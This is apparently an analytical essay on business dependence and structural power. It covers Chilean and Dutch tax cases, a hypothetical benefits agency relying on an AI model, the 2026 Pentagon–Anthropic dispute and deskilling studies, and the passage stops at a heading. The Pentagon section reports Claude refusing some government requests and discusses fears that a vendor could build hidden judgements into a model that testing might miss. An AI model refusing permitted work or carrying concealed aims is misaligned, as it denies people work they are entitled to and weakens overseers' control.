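Her case is a tax reform that President Michelle Bachelet introduced shortly after taking office in 2014. Students had held mass protests in 2011 and 2012 about education and inequality, and Bachelet wanted to raise 3% of national income, mostly from the rich, to pay for schools and universities. According to a UK government economic update (2014), the bill that reached the Senate would raise corporate tax in stages from 20% to 25% and replace a tax incentive for firms that reinvested their profits.

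Business leaders warned that investment would fall and unemployment would rise. In August the government reached an agreement with the opposition after making changes that encouraged business investment, according to a later UK government update. Corporate tax would still rise to between 25% and 27%, and the government kept its revenue target. Fairfield nevertheless judges that the government gave way on core parts of the bill that business opposed, largely because of structural power.

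The economy made the warnings easy to believe. The UK government's *Chile* (2014) reports that the growth forecast for the year had halved to 2% and that analysts expected investment to fall by 6%. A mining boom and rebuilding after an earthquake were both ending, but firms had also put plans on hold while they waited for the new tax rules. An official looking at these figures in July couldn't have known how much of the fall was due to the bill.

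The warnings alone don't establish what she did believe. Fairfield quotes a student leader who called the entrepreneurs' negotiating position disgraceful for a democracy, because they were threatening a slowdown they themselves would cause. That is good evidence of what business leaders said, but evidence of what officials believed would have to come from the officials' papers or from interviews with people in the finance ministry. The content of the August changes fits a fear of lost investment, but the changes also won over opposition parties, so officials may have made them to secure those parties' votes.

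Lobbying can also produce the belief that higher taxes will hurt investment. Business regularly makes this claim, and officials often don't believe it. Fairfield argues that they are more likely to take it seriously when it comes from people with technical expertise, access to the media or close relationships with policymakers. In her longer article, *Structural power in comparative political economy* (2015), she adds that business influence is more extensive and consistent when both kinds of power are strong. Public pressure can offset them. The student protests had put the reform on the agenda, but business won its concessions while politicians were negotiating the details, when few people were mobilising for the reform.

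At the benefits agency, an investigator should find out when officials first believed that replacing the model would take nine months, and who told them. If the figure came from their own engineers, that supports dependence as the explanation. If it came from the model firm's account manager and nobody checked it, lobbying created the fear of a long replacement, which might have taken only three months.

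*The Political Economy of Progressive Tax Reform in Chile* (Fairfield 2014) describes how Chile's earlier governments found a way to test such fears. They introduced some tax increases for a limited period, including a rise in corporate tax in 1990. Whenever one was due to expire, they renewed it or made it permanent, and could argue convincingly that it hadn't hurt investment. Business leaders eventually stopped believing that any increase was temporary. The agency could run a similar test by turning the model off in one office for a month. If the backlog barely grew and the agency then bargained harder at the next renewal, that would be some evidence that fear had held it back before.

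### The Dutch dividend tax

Dutch ministers defended an unpopular tax cut for a year, then dropped it within days of one company changing its plans. Babic and colleagues follow the policy from its origins, so they can compare what changed with what stayed the same.

In October 2017 a new coalition under Mark Rutte announced that it would abolish the tax on dividends. None of the governing parties had proposed this in its election platform. Dutch shareholders could already deduct the tax from their income tax, so only foreign shareholders would gain. The government first expected the abolition to cost €1.4bn, and later €1.9bn.

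Large companies had wanted abolition for at least ten years. Shell, Unilever, Philips and AkzoNobel lobbied the finance ministry from 2007, and approached Rutte two months after he first became prime minister in 2010. In 2009 the employers' association published a report by academics on how to attract head offices, and investigators later found that Shell had probably paid for the report. None of this worked at the time. The Labour Party opposed abolition and was in government for most of those years. When it was out of office between 2010 and 2012, the financial crisis had left little money for tax cuts.

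By 2017 Labour was out of government again and the economy was doing well. Unilever also had a new exit option. After the American food company Kraft Heinz tried to take it over, Unilever planned to merge its separate Dutch and British companies into one, with a head office in either country, and its managers could now mention that choice to ministers. Rutte argued that without abolition companies would leave and jobs would go, although the government's own economic forecasters expected no positive effect on employment.

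In April 2018 the government published memos about the decision, five months after denying that it had them. It also emerged that the coalition's negotiators had consulted Shell and Unilever. Public support for abolition fell from 25% in November 2017 to 13% in September 2018, and even the American Chamber of Commerce, which had lobbied for the measure, withdrew its support. The cabinet kept to its plan. On 5 October it emerged that Unilever had dropped its move to Rotterdam because of opposition from its shareholders. Within hours the government said it would reconsider, and a few days later it replaced the abolition with less contentious tax breaks for companies.

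Lobbying had gone on throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the policy appeared in 2017 or disappeared in 2018. Public opposition had grown for most of a year without changing the cabinet's position. Unilever changed its choice of head office just before the government reversed the policy. The timing of the reversal is much stronger evidence than the timing of the announcement, because in 2017 the coalition, the budget and Unilever's plans had all changed at about the same time.

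Two other readings of the reversal are possible. Ministers may have wanted to abandon an unpopular policy and used Unilever's decision to stay in London as an excuse. But they didn't retreat in August, when a higher cost estimate gave them a good opportunity. At the time, Rutte's party was threatening to leave the coalition if its partners backed out. Or ministers may have sincerely believed that the tax cut was good for the country, and lost their reason for it once Unilever stayed. To separate this from dependence, one can ask whether they would have wanted the cut if every head office had been certain to stay. Rutte came close to answering when he called abolition a "bizarre measure" and said nobody would give foreign investors tax advantages just for fun.

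Babic and colleagues also show how to break structural power into links that an investigator can check. In Lindblom's argument, the links run from firms to their workers, and from workers to the government they can vote out. For the agency's cloud host, the links might run from the host to the payment system, from the payment system to claimants angry about late payments, and from those claimants to the minister. If a backup system could keep payments going for six months, the second link is weak, and the minister has little to fear from the host suddenly withdrawing.

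They chose their case by Culpepper's three criteria, which also suit AI suppliers. The investigator should start with a decision that many people inside or outside the agency opposed, because she can learn little from a renewal that everyone wanted. She should find something that strengthened or weakened the supplier's hold over time. She should also record contacts with the supplier separately from evidence about exit options. For the second criterion, she can list dates, such as the day a rival's model passed the agency's security checks or the day the agency gained the right to export its data. If the agency starts refusing the supplier's requests within a week of such a date, and nothing else has changed, dependence probably explains its earlier compliance.

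### When nobody said anything

Rutte's ministers at least discussed what they were doing. An agency that expects a refusal may never ask for a lower fee. Woll's study contains a similar problem on a larger scale. She argues that the structural power of finance was greatest when banks did nothing together, because their failure to organise left governments to carry the cost of stabilising the economy. Five model firms could likewise decline to share the cost of an emergency backup, so that the ministry pays for all of it. There would be no meeting to find in anyone's diary. (Competition law may also have kept the firms from talking to each other, so their inaction isn't proof of anything by itself.)

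Abandoned drafts are often the best evidence of whether dependence changed an outcome. In Chile between 1990 and 2010, the finance ministry sounded out legislators and business associations before it sent a tax bill to Congress, and discarded options that it found lacked support or would provoke strong opposition from business. Senior officials thought larger tax increases desirable, but someone who studied only the bills would have seen modest proposals and concluded that the governments wanted little.

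A discarded draft still doesn't show which reaction officials feared. In Chile, officials often feared a veto in Congress or a quarrel with business associations whose cooperation they needed on other matters. Anticipating this kind of political opposition is different from fearing that investors would move their money elsewhere.

At the benefits agency, the investigator could compare the first draft of a contract with the version sent to the model firm. Suppose the first draft gave the agency the right to publish error rates, and the version history shows that a purchasing manager deleted the clause with the comment "they'll never accept this." The comment is evidence of an anticipated reaction. She should then ask him what he thought would happen if the clause stayed in. He may have expected the firm to walk away and leave the agency without a model for nine months, or to complain to the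 minister. Or he may have meant only that the negotiation would run past Christmas.

When there are no drafts, it helps to compare dependent bodies with less dependent ones. Suppose 40 agencies rent the same model. Twenty could replace it within a month, and 15 of them have asked for the right to publish error rates. The other 20 would need at least a year, and only 6 of them have asked. Dependence may be discouraging the second group from asking. But agencies that can switch easily may also have better engineers, who would have asked even if switching were hard.

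A change in exit options can separate the two. Suppose a new conversion tool lets the second group also replace the model within a month, and over the next year another 7 of them ask, bringing the total to 13. If requests from the first group hardly change, better engineers can't explain the increase, because the second group still has the same staff. The investigator should check that nothing else, such as a letter from a regulator, reached only the second group that year.

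### When to report "not shown"

Sometimes the evidence fits two explanations equally well. Suppose an agency renewed its contract, officials knew that leaving would take nine months, and the model had also scored highest in a fair test. Both dependence and agreement on the merits pass their hoop tests. Unless the investigator can find a draft, a comparison or a change in exit options that distinguishes between them, she should report that she has not shown that dependence affected the renewal.

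She should report the same when the answer depends on which reasonable numbers she picks. If colleagues would accept any prior between 0.10 and 0.50, and think the memo is 1.5 to 4 times as likely if dependence mattered as if it didn't, the probability that dependence mattered could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.80, and reporting only 0.63 would hide that uncertainty.

The absence of a memo is weaker evidence when the agency deletes records. If the agency keeps everything, the absence lowers the probability from 0.30 to 0.17. If it deletes most messages after 90 days and only one such memo in ten survives, the absence lowers it only to 0.29. A refusal to release papers doesn't prove that they contain something damaging, but the Dutch memos are a reason to keep asking after an official denial.

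"Not shown" is a weaker finding than "made no difference". To support "made no difference", the investigator would need positive evidence, such as emails in which officials agree that they could leave within a fortnight and choose to stay because the model is good. A finding of "not shown" also doesn't change the measurement of dependence, since the agency would still take nine months to replace its model, whatever the reason for the last renewal.

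## A full example: the US government, Anthropic and its customers in 2026

For most of 2026, the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought over who decides what the military may do with Claude, Anthropic's model. The fight produced memos, emails and two court rulings, so an investigator can apply the steps she used on the benefits agency to real parties. In June, a separate government order cut off customers who were not involved in the fight.

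### From contract to ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts of up to $200m each with Anthropic and three other AI companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without human involvement.

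That autumn the Pentagon asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. He and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording for three months.

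On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the Pentagon or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letters arrived on 4 March. According to CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row*, no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

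### Two lawsuits, two results

The Pentagon had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the government's orders on 26 March. On 27 August she struck down the designation under the first law and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers.

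On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the two results don't conflict. The first law concerns an "adversary" who might compromise a military system, whereas the second covers "any person" who might manipulate one. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the ruling doesn't stop other agencies from using Claude.

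On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

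The Pentagon argues that a supplier shouldn't choose which lawful missions the military can carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). Commanders also have to know that software will work when they need it. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, a call nobody could count on making under attack. The appeals court's majority thought this kind of worry was reasonable. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

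Anthropic argues that it knows how its model fails and may decline to sell it for uses it considers unsafe. The Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Lin wrote in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Michael replied that her decision contained dozens of factual errors (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the appeals court, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far, according to the opinion site PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

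These arguments conflict less than the insults suggest. The Pentagon may well need a supplier that sets no limits of its own, but it doesn't follow that a firm making army boots should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

### Claude's effect on military decisions

Very little is publicly known about whether Claude has changed military decisions. The Pentagon has used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, according to the appeals court (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)). The Congressional Research Service lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses. Neither source describes a decision that came out differently because of Claude. An analyst might have reached the same conclusion without it, or reached it an hour later.

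In the incident that upset the Pentagon most, an Anthropic executive asked a software contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Michael took this as a sign that the company might interfere. According to Lin's order, the government's evidence didn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use. None of this shows what Claude contributed to the operation.

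Refusals are slightly better evidence because they are a difference we can observe. PJ Media reports that Claude refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. In 2025, Claude also refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. Claude Gov is the version for national security work, which the Pentagon had used since March of that year. But someone whose request Claude refuses may rephrase it, do the work by hand or give up, and only giving up is likely to change a decision much.

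The Pentagon could test how Claude affects its analysts' assessments by giving two groups the same old intelligence files, letting one group use Claude, and comparing the results. Anthropic couldn't run this study on real files, because it can't see what the Pentagon asks Claude. So there is no public evidence either that Claude is deciding whom America attacks or that it makes no difference to the military.

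### Who controlled Claude's use

Control is much better documented, because both courts had to consider it:

| Point of control | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Training, including what Claude refuses | Anthropic |
| Permitted military uses | Anthropic and the Pentagon, by contract |
| Approval of each new model | The Pentagon, after testing by its own staff and cloud providers |
| A model already running on military systems | The Pentagon, which could stop using it, while Anthropic could not change it or shut it down |
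| Use by other federal agencies | The President, until Lin blocked his order |
| Foreigners' access to two new models in June | The Commerce Department |

The two limits on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have learned if officers had broken them.

Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't, and the government didn't rebut this evidence. A deployed Claude model is static, and changing it means training a new model to replace it. The government then relied instead on the worry that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgements into a model before delivering it.

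The appeals court accepted that second worry. It held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the military even if the company can't access a model afterwards, as Mondaq explains. The two courts' descriptions of Anthropic's control are compatible, because the company shapes what a model will do before handing it over and loses access to it after that.

It's hard to know how much to fear that kind of control. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin noted that nothing in the administrative record explains why the tests would miss a hidden bias. They still might miss one, since xAI apparently didn't expect Grok to look up Elon Musk's opinions, and that was an accident nobody had tried to conceal. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Google and xAI also train their models, so switching to them gives the Pentagon different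 contract terms but doesn't remove the worry.

### Who depended on whom

The Pentagon could spend at most $200m over two years under its contract with Anthropic, and it might have spent far less. Spread evenly, that ceiling is $100m a year. In February 2026 Anthropic announced "run-rate" revenue of $14bn, which is an estimate of a year's sales based on the company's current performance. The contract was therefore worth at most about 0.7% of annual revenue at the February rate, and about 0.2% at the $47bn rate that Anthropic announced in May. Dividing the full $200m by the February figure gives 1.4%, but that compares two years of spending with one year of sales.

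On those numbers, Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. But the ban also threatened its sales to companies that work for the Pentagon. In court, Anthropic said it feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. Even $2bn would be ten times the contract's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the ban, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

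Anthropic had reasons to present the damage differently to different audiences. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected, while the company's lawyers were preparing to tell judges about losses in the billions. Both could be true, because customers may leave even when the law doesn't require it. The company's run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May, so the ban didn't cripple it. But Lin blocked Hegseth's order after four weeks, so the revenue doesn't show what the order would have done if it had stayed in force. Claude also became the most popular free app on Apple's American store the day after the order, which suggests that the publicity attracted some customers as well as frightening others.

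The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic looks strongest in February. Until shortly before the ban, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. Other agencies left faster, which supports this. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from 5 March, which would have ended on 1 September, though Mondaq gives the deadline as 30 September. Lin's injunction can't explain the slow pace, because it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* also reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said at the time that the ban still stood.

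A department that believes a supplier might sabotage it is unlikely to keep that supplier for another six months if it could leave in a week. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude also suggests that the Pentagon depended on the company, unless he was bluffing. But he told Amodei at the same meeting that he had many other vendors to choose from. If he believed this, he may have underestimated the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. On Fairfield's account, officials bargain based on how dependent they think they are, rather than how dependent they actually are.

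By 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems. The agreements gave it eight potential replacements but did not mean that any of them was working yet, and the Congressional Research Service still lists the cost and difficulty of switching between models as a question for Congress. The government also still wanted Anthropic's best work. News reports in April described the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, beginning to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws. The other suppliers may have had nothing as good for that purpose.

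Both sides had something to lose, but neither gave way on the two limits. Anthropic's leverage over the Pentagon probably slowed the exit, but it didn't get the limits into a new contract.

### Contract terms or public criticism?

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and so about what officials would have done if Anthropic had rejected the clause but said nothing in public. The appeals court's majority thought officials would still have excluded Claude, because the refusal was their reason. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic. An investigator can use process tracing to examine the same evidence.

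Hegseth's ultimatum is good evidence for the majority's view. He attached the threat to the contract clause, and he made it two days before Amodei's public refusal, so that statement can't have prompted it. Anthropic had also campaigned about AI safety for years without any penalty. (Amodei had published an essay and given a newspaper interview on the subject earlier in 2026, so public criticism could still have contributed to the ultimatum.)

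Lin relied on other facts. The two limits had been in place throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. It identified no supply chain risk until 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced one. In his memo of that date, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Two days later he was trying to close a deal with Anthropic, which someone who seriously expected sabotage wouldn't do. On the morning of 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here."

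That email fits a third explanation at least as well, that Hegseth used the designation to make Anthropic sign. That would be a deliberate use of the government's position, and it may have had little to do with sabotage or speech.

The parts of the ban may have had different causes. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, since the Pentagon had decided in January to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. The refusal doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for unrelated work. Punishment or pressure would explain that, and the public evidence doesn't clearly show which it was. Unlike an investigator, Lin had a legal rule that made it unnecessary to tell them apart. The government had to prove that it would have done the same without any wish to retaliate.

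### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5 was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models.

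A different department issued this order under different powers, and the available evidence doesn't connect it to the quarrel over weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts thought the order was meant to keep the Chinese government from accessing Mythos. Others complained that the process behind the reversal was opaque.

American customers lost the models through two decisions. Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off American citizens too, though the order didn't require it. Anthropic may have had little practical choice. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, and a bank with 5,000 employees can't easily promise that no foreign national will open a particular program. Customers abroad would have lost access even if Anthropic had solved that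 problem immediately.

Those foreign customers are the clearest case of structural power in this example. The order applied whether they used Fable 5 to attack a power station or to translate menus. They hadn't broken any terms, weren't parties to either lawsuit, and had no contract with the Commerce Department that they could threaten to cancel. Farrell and Newman would call this a chokepoint, because the American government decided what was available to users in every other country by controlling one company.

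The power to cut customers off is separate from how much harm the cutoff does. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have built much around it. The order covered only the two new models, and a customer could presumably go back to an older Claude. The harm would have been greater for an organisation that had already replaced its old system, or if the order had covered every Claude model.

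Suppose that the benefits agency is in Europe and that an order like this one disables its model. Eighteen days of temporary caseworkers, at £200,000 a month, would cost about £120,000. But on the first day nobody could have known that the interruption would last eighteen days. If the agency had assumed the worst and paid £600,000 to move to another model, it would have spent five times as much as it would have by waiting. The same government could also cut off the new model if it came from Google.

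This is why the Pentagon's eight new agreements would do little to reassure a foreign government. The Pentagon wanted a supplier that accepted its terms, and any capable company would do. A foreign government worried about Washington needs a supplier that Washington can't give orders to, or an open-weight model on its own machines. The Congressional Research Service says the sudden loss of the two models reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to rely less on American technology. Governments had been making speeches about technological independence for years, so better evidence that the order caused these efforts would be money or contracts that ministries approved after 12 June and had not planned in May.

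### Which claims of power hold up

The American government had structural power over foreign users of the two models, as the June order showed. It also had power over Anthropic through the company's other customers. Federal agencies cut Anthropic off within days, and private firms began reviewing their contracts before any court had ruled on whether Hegseth could make them do so. Both kinds of power had limits. Commerce reversed its order, Lin stopped the wider boycott, and Anthropic had still not signed the Pentagon's clause when the appeals court ruled in September.

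As a large buyer, the government also has the power to set terms. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI supplier, regardless of what each might have preferred. The eight companies may have accepted the Pentagon's terms because they feared losing its business, but that is unproven. They may have had no objection to the terms, and Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

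Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The public evidence doesn't support that. Anthropic could decline to sell Claude for two purposes and could train it to refuse certain requests, but it couldn't stop an operation in progress. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, the company wanted a say over exceptions to its two limits, which is much less than a veto over operations. Anthropic had a strong bargaining position while no other company's model could run in the classified cloud, but it was losing that position by May.

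Anthropic had less leverage because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If all of them had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits, compel a company to drop them or do without frontier models. We don't know whether any of the eight now has leverage over the Pentagon, because nobody has published how long it would take to replace one. Each should have less than Anthropic had in February because the Pentagon has eight to choose from, unless it lets one company's system become the only one that works for something important. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon also reportedly led some users to uninstall ChatGPT.

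Anthropic told the appeals court that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If they are right, some suppliers will stop asking for limits they would once have sought. An investigator with access to draft contracts could compare the restrictions suppliers proposed before 27 February with those they proposed afterwards.

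## How reliance on AI advice can turn into dependence

The Pentagon depended less on Anthropic once it had signed up other suppliers, but dependence can also grow. The benefits agency could become more dependent even if the model, the contract and the number of rival suppliers stayed the same, so an estimate of how long it would need to leave its supplier can go out of date.

Dependence would probably grow in steps. Caseworkers follow the model's advice because it is useful, so they get less practice at judging files themselves. Managers then rebuild procedures around the model, perhaps by allowing eight minutes for a file instead of twenty, or by dropping the course on self-employed earnings. If the agency later wants to stop using the model, fewer people can do the work without it, so leaving takes longer, which makes the firm's terms harder to refuse.

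| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Staff follow useful advice | Strong, from experiments with judges and caseworkers, though the size of the effect varies |
| Staff practise less and lose skill | Good for short laboratory tasks, mixed for professionals |
| Managers rebuild procedures around the tool | Many historical cases with other technologies, few measurements for AI |
| Leaving becomes slower | Mostly arithmetic and single cases |
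| The supplier's terms become harder to refuse | Bargaining experiments support it in general, but not for AI suppliers in particular |

A study that followed one organisation through all five steps would be better evidence than separate studies of each, but it would take years.

Procedures can tie an agency to a tool that isn't especially good. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) explains that lock-in often comes less from technical superiority than from sunk costs, routines, the need to coordinate and sometimes small accidents. A manager who cut the time allowed for each file during one busy spring may not have seen this as a decision about suppliers, but reversing it would mean hiring more staff.

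Training can also disappear before the tool is ready to do the task. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to pay for learning it, which makes them more likely to need the AI. For example, the agency might cancel its course after seeing only a sales presentation for the tool.

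### Losing skill in the laboratory

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people did arithmetic or reading-comprehension tasks. Participants given AI help did better while they had it. When the researchers withdrew it after 10 to 15 minutes, those participants did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The experiments are good evidence of an immediate effect, but they can't show what happens to an official with twenty years' experience. Some participants may also have given up because they were annoyed at losing the help.

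How people use the help seems to matter more than how often they ask for it. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked a simulated assistant for help more often when asking cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it had gone. But their later skill depended more closely on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on the number of requests. (People who found the puzzles hard may also have asked more.)

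*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an assistant when they got feedback on how they were using it. The agency could try something similar by asking caseworkers to enter a provisional decision before they see the model's recommendation. This would keep them practising and supply the before-and-after records that an investigator needs to measure the model's influence.

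### The Polish endoscopy study

The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Some of these spots are adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Hospitals judge the doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

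In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the results. Before the centres introduced AI software, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Once they were using it routinely, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they still did without it (22.4%). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

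The 95% confidence interval for the fall in adenoma detection runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, HMP Global Learning Network reports. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Budzyń and colleagues concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce unaided detection.

They were right to be cautious, because the study compared two periods and the software wasn't the only thing that changed between them. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, as noting that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so doctors might have missed more adenomas because they were tired or hurried. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other published criticisms: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long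 doctors spent looking, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The lack of a significant fall is surprising if the doctors had lost skill, but advanced growths are rarer, and a study of this size could easily miss a fall in their detection.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

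| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients while working without it for others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. If so, the benefits agency's caseworkers might need a few weeks to get used to working alone rather than months of retraining.

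The Norwegian trial can't rule out a smaller lasting loss. The data for the experienced doctors are consistent with odds of detection up to 24% lower afterwards. The software also gave them no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it, in which case they couldn't have become dependent on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The others had up to two years' more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

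Two smaller pieces of evidence also count against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates held up after the software arrived. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and found that learning with the software improved the quality of trainees' later work. But six people are too few to settle the matter, and finding polyps isn't much like reading benefit claims, so an agency would have to test its own staff.

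### Forty caseworkers over five years

Suppose that all 40 of the agency's caseworkers can decide claims without the model today, and that this number falls by 15% a year. After five years the share remaining is

0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44,

or about 18 people. Nobody has to forget anything for this to happen. If six of the 40 leave each year, and every recruit learns the job with the model, the number who can work without it falls at about that rate through staff turnover alone.

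The original exit estimate of £2.4m covered nine months of temporary caseworkers and £600,000 for the move. It assumed that all 40 permanent caseworkers could still decide claims. Suppose that the agency must now also pay £5,000 a month to cover for each one who can't, and that four of the nine months are needed for checking the new model against decisions that caseworkers make unaided. Eighteen caseworkers would need 8.9 months for checks that 40 could finish in four.

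| Years from now | Caseworkers who can decide unaided | Months to replace the model | Extra staff cost per month | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 9.0 | £200,000 | £2.4m |
| 1 | 34 | 9.7 | £230,000 | £2.8m |
| 3 | 25 | 11.4 | £275,000 | £3.7m |
| 5 | 18 | 13.9 | £310,000 | £4.9m |

The loss doubles even if yearly trials show that the model still adds exactly 4 percentage points to the refusal rate. The trials also become harder to run, because they need caseworkers who can decide without the model. By the fifth year, an unaided group picked at random would consist mostly of people who had never worked without the model, so the result would reflect both the model's influence and their inexperience.

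The firm benefits at renewal. After five years, nine months' notice runs out 4.9 months before the replacement is ready, and leaving costs

(9 × £50,000) + (4.9 × £310,000) + £600,000 ≈ £2.6m.

Spread over a three-year contract, that is about 57% of the £1.5m fee, compared with 23% in the original estimate. The firm could therefore raise its price by more than twice as much before the agency would save money by leaving.

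These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If caseworkers regain their skill within six weeks, most of the extra cost disappears. If half of each year's recruits are trained to decide claims unaided, about 29 caseworkers can still do so after five years, and the loss is £3.3m instead of £4.9m.

### What to measure again

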